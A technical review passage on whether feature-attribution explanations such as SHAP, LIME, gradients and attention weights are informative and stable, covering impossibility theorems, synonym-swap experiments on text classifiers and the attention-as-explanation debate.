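The results depend heavily on the class. The paper covers decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of threshold tests, and anchors, which are rules such as "income above 40,000 and age below 30". Each anchor is reported with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as $x_0$. For text, a rule can require certain words to be present, which makes anchors similar to highlights.

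| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 | Functions with limited slope and limited curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |

For gradients, the proof takes a function that fits the random labels and alters it in a tiny region around $x_0$ so that its slope there matches the explanation, without worsening the fit to the labels. Limiting the slope alone does not prevent this, because a small ripple can have any slope within the limit. Preventing it also requires a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes.

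The SHAP result is more surprising because SHAP uses the model's outputs over a wide area. Its scores at $x_0$ depend on the overall average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features are continuous, a randomly drawn point almost never shares one. A deep tree can therefore produce the required scores through its outputs at those points and still fit everything else freely. The same holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature. SHAP reports each feature's contribution to such models exactly, but we cannot infer what an income of 41,238 contributes from what an income of 41,237 contributes.

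A perfect anchor is informative however deep the trees are, because it guarantees the label over a whole region. A developer could make uninformative explanations informative by showing that the model is simple, or by attesting that the model's explanations barely change within a stated distance of the input. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with limited slopes, a gradient becomes informative once it comes with such a stability certificate.

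Stability can conflict with other things users want. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations That Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust*, proved that no attribution method can always point users towards a better outcome and also change only gradually as the input changes. For example, if a model approves anyone whose score is above 1 or below −1, an applicant at 0.1 should move up and one at −0.1 should move down. An attribution that changes gradually between them passes through zero, where it recommends neither direction. A sudden change in an explanation is therefore not always a fault, since it may be needed to give both applicants the right direction.

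An explanation counts as "informative" here if it reduces complexity at all, however slightly. Failing this test is serious, but passing it doesn't show that an explanation is useful. Günther and colleagues make a similar point about curvature, noting that accurate image classifiers with limited curvature exist, but nobody knows how much curvature a practically useful explanation can tolerate.

They also consider the objection that a local explanation only has to give the reason for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that these algorithms compute their scores by probing the model at other inputs, so the scores should narrow down how the model behaves on those inputs. This seems right for gradients and SHAP, which only summarise how outputs vary, but less convincing for a method that records the steps of the computation. The team nevertheless finds it hard to imagine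 current methods being suitable for audits or high-risk uses, where the law may require explanations. In a follow-up, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) add that explanations often do not mean what people intuitively expect.

### Features that carry the same information

Even when everyone agrees on the question, correlated features can make the answer depend on the method. Suppose two features are always equal and the model uses only the first. Shapley values require the model's output when some features are unknown, and there are two standard ways to calculate it. The conditional version averages the output over inputs consistent with the known features. Knowing either feature then reveals the other, so each gets half the credit, even though the model never uses the second. The interventional version fills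 in the unknown features independently of the known ones and correctly gives all the credit to the first.

But the interventional version runs the model on inputs where the two features differ, which never occur in the data. Günther and colleagues construct a case where changing the model's outputs on such inputs can alter the SHAP scores without changing any prediction on real data, so SHAP is again uninformative. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves that exact Shapley explanations can also violate a consistency condition when one feature is computed from another.

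A different problem arises when a developer trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of the following properties:

- It is faithful, so it places one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when the model is retrained from a different random start.
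- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores.)

The proof needs only two features and two models. Income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated in lending data, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must put one of the features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the ratio.

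Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The size of the problem varies by type of model. In random forests, which average many independently trained trees, correlated features have nearly equal importance. For neural networks, the theorem applies only if training tends to make one feature in each correlated group dominant. The paper also misdescribes the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP does.

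The theorem concerns a feature's importance across a whole dataset, so it does not directly cover the highlight on a single review, but something similar could happen there. If the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" were retrained, it might rely more on one header word than the other. Averaging scores over many retrained models produces a stable tie, which suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support. But someone disputing a decision needs to know about the one model that made it, and a highlight that changes after retraining may be correct for each model.

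### Do trained networks behave this badly?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about the worst model in a class, which training is not designed to find. They offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. One is a calculation for the functions $ax^n - x$, a class too simple to meet the richness condition. When $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution and certain baselines are used, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

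The other is an experiment on ordinary networks trained on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. The team trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test examples. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then checked how well the attribution scores predicted these results.

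SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases, and nothing indicated in advance which would happen. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

The tabular results are stronger than the image results. For images, each "feature" was a single pixel, the team sampled only ten pixels, and they had to approximate SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels. People also rarely use an image highlight to predict the effect of changing one pixel slightly. Still, the experiment makes it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived functions. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) similarly concludes that neither local Shapley values nor LIME reliably detects which features matter locally, even with exact computation and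 independent features.

### Do the theorems cover text?

None of those experiments used text, and the proofs do not automatically apply to it. Words do not vary continuously, and although their embeddings do, a slightly altered embedding usually corresponds to no word. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their argument also works for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A position in a sentence could hold any of thousands of words, so the theorem plausibly extends to the effect of replacing a word. It extends less easily to features that record only whether a word is present or absent. In a model with a single such feature, a complete attribution equals the effect of deleting the word.

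In Günther and colleagues' analysis, switching to discrete features reverses the formal result. They prove that SHAP is informative when the model's output is constant within each cell of a known grid, and words that are either present or absent form such a grid, with two cells per word. This offers little reassurance, because each of the billion-odd fragments of a 30-word review could have its own output, and SHAP supplies only 30 equations about them. The proof also needs more than a billion sample points for a review of that length.

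When features are words that are either present or absent, the main obstacle is interaction between them. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word from a text that contains both lowers the output by 1, and so does deleting both words. To predict all three effects, each word's score would have to be 1 and the two scores would have to add up to 1, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on this kind of prediction error for any set of per-feature scores. Based on calculations with up to 20 features, it conjectures that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features.

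The average error per deletion doesn't grow this way, because the number of possible deletions also doubles with each word. If a model needs all of 20 words, the best possible scores have a total error of about 185,000 over about a million deletions. That is an average of 0.18, compared with 0.33 for two words. However, these scores are only about 0.1 per word, even though deleting any one word lowers the output by 1. You et al. show that a single score for the whole group removes the error completely. A highlight can therefore be accurate if it presents "not bad" as a unit, but not if it scores the two words separately.

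Shapley values for yes/no features can mislead in another way. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job or owns a house, and an applicant has a job but no house. The job alone guarantees approval, and the lack of a house does not help guarantee it. If all four combinations are equally common, the Shapley values are 0.375 for the job and −0.125 for the lack of a house. The value is negative because learning that someone has no house lowers the chance of approval if we don't yet know about the job, but it misleads a reader who wants to know what secured the approval. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that functions with misleading values exist for any number of yes/no features.

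All these methods are reliable for linear models, but the networks behind most language models are not linear in their words. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves this for single-layer transformers, networks built around attention. Attention weights sum to one, so for the text "superb superb" the attention layer averages two identical vectors, and the output is the same as for "superb" alone. A model that adds up word weights would count the word twice. The proof leaves out the information that real transformers have about word order, though the paper also reports experiments in which including it makes no difference. The result rules out an exact match between the two kinds of model across all texts, but scores could still be accurate for deletions from one particular text, which is all that a highlight is usually meant to describe.

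### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know, and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether an output responds to a feature, for instance, one can try n random values of the feature and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, and the feature varies over a range set by δ, this procedure never raises a false alarm and detects a real response with probability

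$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Five runs detect a response 92% of the time with L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

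For text, a direct query can take just one run of the model. Someone who wants to know whether the verdict would stay the same without the word "Iran" can delete the word and run the model again. The theorem does not apply to this method, called occlusion, because its scores need not add up to a particular total. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" also takes one run and avoids testing the model on a broken sentence. But direct queries require access to the model, which a defendant or loan applicant who receives only a printed highlight does not have.

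## Experiments that edit the input

The theorems describe what a highlight can fail to show in the worst case, but researchers have also tested trained models directly. They change an input slightly, confirm that the model still gives the same label, and compare the explanations before and after. Most of the evidence that highlights are unstable comes from these experiments, which assume that similar inputs with the same output involve similar reasoning.

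Ghorbani, Abid and Zou set the pattern for these experiments in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2019). They call an interpretation fragile if someone can alter the input in a way that substantially changes the interpretation but not the predicted label. Working with image classifiers, they found such alterations, too small for people to see, for Integrated Gradients and other methods. Subhash, Chen and colleagues explain in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that the search could aim to lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, raise the scores in a region picked beforehand, or move the map's centre of mass. On a medical scan, such an alteration could draw a doctor's attention away from a tumour without changing the diagnosis.

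For images, the usual measure of instability is the largest change in the explanation E within a distance r of the input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \|E(x')-E(x)\|$$

Researchers who work with text have to decide which word replacements count as small, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. The results depend heavily on that decision.

### Swapping synonyms

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, tested Integrated Gradients and LIME on film reviews and news items, using three classifiers built on the language model BERT or its close relatives. One classifier had extra training on deliberately misleading inputs to make its predictions harder to disrupt.

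Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and a near neighbour of it in a space of synonyms. The edited sentence had to stay close to the original on an automatic measure of meaning and keep the same label. From the edits that met these conditions, a program kept the one that changed the scores most. For comparison, the team also picked qualifying edits at random.

These are the rank correlations between the original and new scores for Integrated Gradients on single sentences from film reviews. The ranges cover the three classifiers:

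| Share of words swapped | Edits chosen to change the scores | Edits chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.53–0.65 | 0.73–0.81 |
| 40–50% | 0.14–0.42 | 0.36–0.48 |

The sentences average 19 words, so "under 10%" usually means a single word. The paper's main result is that the correlation drops by over 20% at this level. But random swaps account for more than half of the drop in each classifier, which means that much of the instability occurs without an adversary.

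Rank correlation also counts changes that a highlight would not show. Sinha and colleagues also measured what share of the words in the top half of the ranking stayed there. With under 10% of words swapped, 75–77% stayed after the chosen edits and 79–81% after random ones. A highlight that marked half the sentence would therefore have changed only slightly more under attack than under random swaps. Shorter highlights may be less stable, since they depend on the order of a few words at the top.

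Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar attack on a larger scale, using six types of network and five datasets and swapping up to 40% of words. They tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. In every combination they tried, their edits lowered the correlation more than random swaps. With the two gradient methods, no type of network was clearly more stable than the others, but attention weights in the larger language models seemed more stable than the other explanations.

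Edits designed for one model and explanation method often worked on others. The team also compiled a fixed list of word replacements that lowered the correlations without querying the target model. They take this as further evidence of fragility, but the list includes "cinematographic" for "movie", "tar" for "oil" and "whopping" for "great". These substitutions make a text strange, and if several models and explanation methods all respond to them, perhaps the models really do process the text differently.

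Sinha and colleagues' edits have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so odd wording raises it. Perplexity averaged 131 for their original review sentences and between 238 and 287 for the edited ones.

A second paper by Ivankay's group tries to account for this. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, take replacements from a language model, which proposes words that fit the context. They then divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

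$$k(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{d\bigl(E(x'),E(x)\bigr)}{d_s(x',x)}$$

Here d is 0 when the two sets of scores correlate perfectly and 1 when they are exactly opposed, and $d_s$ is the distance between the texts on an automatic measure such as similarity of meaning. A method does worse if a smaller edit is enough to disrupt its scores. One example is a dismissive film review that reads "press the delete key". The earlier attack changed "press" to "newspaper", which gave a ratio of 1.1. The new one changed it to "hit", which gave a ratio of 30, and the correlation between the old and new scores fell to −0.05.

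"Hit" is a much better synonym, but with so few words, a change in one or two scores can change the correlation substantially. "Hit" is also a common term of praise in film reviews, so the classifier may have processed it differently. In another example, the headline "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" became "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The automatic measure gave a similarity of 0.97, but it compared the full news items, and most of the text below the headline was unchanged. "Playoffs" and "steelers" are far better clues that an article is about sport than "week" and "streak", so an accurate highlight should shift to them.

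### How much LIME varies on an unchanged text

LIME fits its linear model to randomly chosen fragments of the text, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. Suppose two words have true scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and with 500 fragments each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, LIME puts the words in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of fragments, so using 4,500 fragments cuts it to a third, and LIME then gets the order wrong in about 2% of runs.

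In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured this variation before testing any edits. They fault Sinha and colleagues for giving LIME only 500 fragments, which exaggerates its instability, and for swapping the words the model relied on most, which naturally changes the explanation. Their own tests used 1,500 to 4,500 fragments, depending on text length. Their attack left the top-ranked words alone and swapped at most 10% of the words, or three words in short texts.

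The table gives the share of LIME's top-ranked words that stayed at the top, with ranges covering three classifiers:

| Texts | Average length | Words compared | LIME rerun, no edit | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 words | top 5 | 82–83% | 72–75% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 words | top 3 | 76–88% | 67–74% |
| Sentences labelled for gender | 11 words | top 2 | 87–93% | 71–78% |

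For film reviews, most of the instability appeared even without edits. A five-word highlight lost nearly one word when the explanation was rerun on the unedited text, and about 1.3 words after the attack. Random synonym swaps preserved 78–84% of the top words, nearly the same as with no edit. The attack changed highlights more in short texts, but swapping three words in an 11-word sentence is not a small edit.

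Some individual cases are harder to dismiss. In one patient's description of a rash and joint pain, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking of words. The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, and neither swap has any medical significance.

Even so, the attack has an advantage over a single rerun because it tries many edits and keeps those after which LIME's output differs most. It therefore also selects the random draws that happen to alter the output most. Suppose that one rerun in ten on an unchanged text loses two of the top five words by chance. Across 20 reruns, the chance of seeing at least one such loss is 88%. An attack's result should therefore be compared with the most different result from the same number of reruns, not with a typical one.

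The choice of similarity measure can matter as much as the edits. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) looked for the fewest swaps that would reduce a LIME explanation's similarity to the original explanation below a set level. They used 20 texts from each of two datasets. On the dataset of symptom descriptions, their better search brought similarity down to 30% for every text under one measure and for none under another.

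One of their measures, rank-biased overlap, shows how this can happen. It compares two ranked lists by

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the share of the top d words that the lists have in common. With p = 0.5, the first word alone carries half the weight. If the top two words trade places and nothing else changes, $A_1$ is 0, every other $A_d$ is 1, and the similarity is 50%. Any highlight of two or more words would look exactly the same. In one of the paper's successful attacks under this measure, changing "really sick" to "truly sick" produced a similarity of 49.1%, which is about the effect of that single exchange.

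Burger and Walter acknowledge that some of the swaps are poor. One that met every automatic condition changed "knees" to "hips" in a description of where a patient had a rash. Counting the fewest swaps is a sensible way to limit this damage, but a single bad swap can change the meaning.

### "A sometimes tedious film"

Sinha and colleagues illustrate their attack with a short negative review. The last column gives the distance, in word positions, that the centre of the scores moved from its original place:

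| Text | Confidence in "negative" | Shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The paper describes the explanations as becoming "senseless" while the model still makes the original prediction. But the model's output changed a great deal. Its confidence in "negative" fell from 0.98 to 0.57, which is close to undecided when there are only two labels. An explanation of the first output should not be expected to fit the last one, and an unchanged highlight would have hidden the change.

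This reply does not explain the second row. The centre had already moved 0.82 positions after one swap, when the confidence had barely changed. That swap replaced "tedious", the word that carried the complaint, which is the kind of edit that Burger and colleagues object to. The measure itself is also unreliable. With $\phi_t$ as the score of the word in position t, the centre is

$$c=\frac{\sum_t t\,\phi_t}{\sum_t \phi_t}$$

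For "not bad", the toy model's Shapley values of 0.75 and −0.25 give c = (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, a position before the first word. When positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero, so a slight change in one score can move the centre a long way.

Falling confidence does not explain all the results either. RoBERTa, one of the three classifiers, kept an average confidence of 0.98 as the attack swapped up to four words, but its explanations still changed. Ivankay and colleagues give the example of a news item about an American air base in Romania. After three swaps, confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new scores was −0.07.

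This example is weakened by one of its swaps, which replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The two names are not synonyms, although the item is still world news. A second weakness is that sizeable changes in a model's output can look small when probabilities are close to 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.97 means the odds fell from 99:1 to about 32:1. An experiment meant to keep the output constant should therefore compare odds or the model's raw scores, because labels and rounded probabilities are too coarse.

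### Is the model or the method unstable?

Editing the input can change a highlight because the model processes the new input differently, or because the explanation method describes the same processing differently. Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of the model from the sensitivity of the explanation. If a model's output changes quickly as its input changes, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too. An explanation can also change faster than the model's output, as the noisy gradients of neural networks often do.

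Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate changes in explanations caused by the model from those caused by the explanation method. In one condition, they added random noise to the word embeddings, which then passed through the model. In the other, they left the model's input unchanged and added noise to its output probabilities, which LIME and two versions of SHAP then used to compute their scores. They chose the amounts of noise so that both conditions reduced the model's accuracy by similar amounts.

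Noise in the embeddings changed the rankings, and more noise changed them more, but noise in the outputs did not change the rankings or the top five words, even at the highest level. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is probably the main source of instability, and that the explanation methods are stable.

The second result may follow from the design. For the predicted label, the noisy output on a fragment z is

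$$\tilde P(z)=\frac{P(z)+\varepsilon}{1+\sum_i \varepsilon_i}$$

where the sum runs over all the labels. The paper's formula gives each label its own noise term but does not vary the noise between fragments. If every fragment receives the same noise, every output shifts by the same amount and then gets divided by the same number. LIME's constant term absorbs the shift, and the division rescales all the word scores equally, so the ranking cannot change as long as the divisor is positive. The same is true of Shapley values, which depend only on differences between outputs.

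The size of the noise supports the same conclusion. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is the full range of a probability. Adding separate noise of that size to each fragment should have scrambled the rankings.

The paper's second argument concerns the equations that LIME solves. A condition number measures how much a linear system can magnify errors. In simulations with 20-word texts, LIME's was between 5 and 7, well under 30, which the paper treats as a danger sign. But with a condition number of 7, a 1% error in the outputs can change the solution by up to 7%, which may be enough to reorder words with similar scores and so change the highlight.

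The reruns of LIME are better evidence on this question. Burger and colleagues changed neither the text nor the model, so LIME itself caused 17–18% of the top words for film reviews to drop out of its explanations. Only methods that sample vary in this way. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores every time once the baseline and the number of steps are set, so its changes under synonym swaps must involve how the model responds to the new words.

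If unstable models were the main problem, making them more robust should make their explanations more stable. Subhash and colleagues report a proof that robust models have more robust explanations than their non-robust counterparts. But in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the classifier with the extra training had the least stable scores of the three. With under 10% of words swapped, its correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.53, against 0.64 and 0.65 for the others. The other two were different models, rather than the same model without the extra training, so this result does not refute the proof.

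### A heatmap that separates from the prediction

The explanation method seems to be at fault in a recent case involving CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. To explain a match, people often compare the caption with each patch of the image and colour the patches that fit best. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, searched for faint changes to an image that would redirect this heatmap without changing the label. In one example, the heatmap moved from a bench towards the ground while CLIP still recognised a bench.

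The experiments covered three versions of CLIP and three collections of photographs. Overlap between the most strongly coloured patches before and after the edits was measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, which means that between about 62% and 93% of the top patches stayed the same. The edits therefore shifted the heatmaps considerably in some settings and only slightly in others.

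CLIP's design helps explain this. The label depends on a summary of the whole image, while the heatmap comes from the separate representations of the patches. The attack moves the patch representations towards a new caption while keeping the label the same. Even in an unedited image, a patch can therefore match the caption well without contributing much to the label, and an unstable heatmap is a sign of this mismatch.

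It is less clear that the model's output stayed constant. The largest reported change in any label's probability was 0.004, which is small only if the probabilities include the scaling factor that CLIP's training applies to its match scores. The formula that the attack uses to preserve the prediction omits this factor, and the paper does not specify whether the reported probabilities include it. Without it, no label out of 1,000 can have a probability above 0.8%, so a change of 0.004 would be large. On ImageNet, one of the collections, the summary of the edited image also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original in two of the three versions, where 1 would mean no change in direction.

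### When a stable highlight would be wrong

A faithful explanation may have to change even if a test keeps the output constant, as it did for the program that checks for "superb" before "delightful". This can happen even when the edit is tiny. If a model outputs the larger of two numbers, each measuring the evidence from one sentence of a review, inputs of 1.01 and 1 give the same output as inputs of 1 and 1.01. But the output depends entirely on the first sentence in one case and on the second in the other, so the gradient correctly moves all the credit from one sentence to the other. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of the two inputs, and about both if it split the credit between the sentences.

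This trade-off between faithfulness and stability is sharpest where a model switches from one piece of evidence to another, but it does not justify every unstable method. Subhash and colleagues cite work in which averaging the explanations of nearby inputs made them both more stable and more faithful, presumably because much of the original variation was noise. A method can also guarantee that its explanations are stable within a stated distance of an input, but they may still be inaccurate.

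Requiring explanations to change slowly everywhere also makes them insensitive to small edits that change the model's prediction, as Subhash and colleagues point out. For example, a method that always highlighted the first three words of a review would keep highlighting them after any synonym swap, but also after a single new word reversed the model's prediction.

### What a fair test holds fixed

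The experiments suggest several conditions that a test should meet to count as evidence against a method. The edit should preserve the meaning that matters for the task, and a person should check this, since replacing "knees" with "hips" passed automatic checks. The model's full output, including its probabilities, should stay nearly constant. The edit should leave the highlighted words alone, because a method cannot highlight a word that has been removed. If the method uses random samples, the test should compare how much the highlights change after the edit with how much they change between reruns on the original text.

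No experiment described here meets all of these conditions. Burger and colleagues come closest. They protected the top-ranked words and measured LIME's own variation, but required only that the label stay the same.

A stricter test would also check whether the model's internal processing had changed. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure that divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the model's internal representation R:

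$$\max_{x'}\frac{\bigl\|\bigl(E(x)-E(x')\bigr)/E(x)\bigr\|}{\bigl\|\bigl(R(x)-R(x')\bigr)/R(x)\bigr\|}$$

A large value means that the explanation changed a lot while the representation changed little. This is better evidence against a method than a changed explanation with a constant label, but measuring it requires access to the model's internals. The measure can also miss faults in a method, because a large change in the representation lowers the value even if the part that changed had no influence on the output.

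The choice of edits depends on whom the test is meant to protect. Random swaps estimate how often an ordinary user would see a highlight change for no good reason. A deliberate search for edits that change the highlight matters when a writer could benefit from misleading the reader, for example when human moderators rely on highlights to review abusive posts. Burger and colleagues ran such a search on 300 hateful tweets. The attack often pushed the most important word out of the top two, and LIME kept 78% of its top two words overall.

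A complete test would also include edits that change the prediction. In the Iran film example, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" reverses the prediction. If a highlight marks only "disappointed" both before and after that edit, it is stable but gives the same reason for two opposite predictions.

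## Experiments that replace attention weights

Because attention weights are inside the model, researchers can overwrite them without changing the text and see whether the output changes. They don't need to check that replacement words are synonyms, and the word representations that the weights combine stay the same. If very different weights give the same output, a highlight based on the original weights is a doubtful explanation of that output.

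Most models in this dispute have a single attention layer. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM processes the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, for each word. The attention layer gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the final classifier receives only the weighted average. With two labels and a linear final step, the score before conversion to a probability is

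$$\text{score}=\sum_t \alpha_t z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the score that the classifier would give to state t alone. To make a highlight, people mark the words with the largest $\alpha_t$. This ignores $z_t$, and assumes that state t still represents word t after the BiLSTM has mixed in information from the rest of the text.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which are a form of occlusion. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across their classification and question-answering tasks, the average τ for BiLSTM models was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on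 70% of pairs. When a simpler layer that processes each word separately replaced the BiLSTM, τ for gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

Jain and Wallace concede that neither comparison method is the ground truth, and that many irrelevant words could lower τ even if the rankings agree on the top few words, the only ones a highlight shows. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

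Next they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally held much of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights α and β by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac12\sum_t\alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t\beta_t\ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

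Identical weights have a divergence of 0. If α and β give weight to entirely different words, every ratio in the formula is 2 and the divergence is at its maximum, ln 2, or about 0.69. Swapping weights of 0.75 and 0.25 between two words gives a divergence of 0.13.

The search often found alternative weights that differed from the originals by almost the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model's positive score was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so a highlight on either one would mislead. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where moving the weights changed the output when a note contained clear signs of the disease.

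The search succeeds partly because the alternative weights only have to preserve one weighted average, taken over 179 values in a film review of average length. If the BiLSTM has spread information about the verdict across all the states, the values of $z_t$ are nearly equal and almost any weights give nearly the same score. But the word "waste" may still have been decisive, because its influence could have reached every other state before the attention layer combined them. The experiment therefore shows that the weights did not determine the output, but it does not show that the highlighted words were unimportant.

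### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected attention weights to zero instead of moving them. They scaled up the remaining weights to sum to one, so that the weighted average would not shrink in a way the classifier had never encountered. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

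Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. However, the effect was often small. In models that weight whole sentences, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of texts on every dataset. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because the evidence is repeated, as when several sentences each show that a question is about sport.

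Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed. They also tried ordering the items by the decision's gradient with respect to each weight. In every model whose states mixed information from several words, removing items in gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as removing them in attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

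### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the correlation results were convincing, but they objected to the search for alternative weights. A component trained together with the rest of the model computes the weights from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. They acknowledge that the attention layer might rate the alternatives as unlikely. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, so an alternative does not make the original false.

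Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) first tested whether the tasks need attention at all. They trained models with all weights fixed to be equal and compared F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number up to 1. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on two news-sorting tasks, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They set the news tasks aside because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a reasonable objection to using those tasks as evidence, but people can still print highlights from such models, and a reader could not tell from the highlights that equal weights work almost as well.

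For a fairer search, they trained a single adversary model per dataset to match the original model's outputs while moving its weights away from the original's. On four datasets, the adversary matched the original's F1 with an average divergence between the weights of 0.41 to 0.51. Pushing the weights further apart usually made the outputs differ too, and by much more than the text-by-text search had suggested. On short film-review sentences, though, the weights could diverge almost freely with little change in the outputs. Retraining the original model from different random starts also changed the weights a great deal for hospital notes on patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes less remarkable.

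If models can make similar predictions but reach them in different ways, the adversarial model does not show that attention is unfaithful. It has its own hidden states, so its attention weights and the original model's could each accurately explain the model they come from.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple diagnostic model that processes each word without its neighbours, and forced it to combine the words using weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores:

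| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights did better than those the diagnostic model learned itself, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's did much worse. On the fourth, anaemia, the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the originals. These results are good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because weights can identify useful words even if the original model got its answer in some other way. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they could contain information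 about the label, as the positions of the selected words did in some select-then-predict models.

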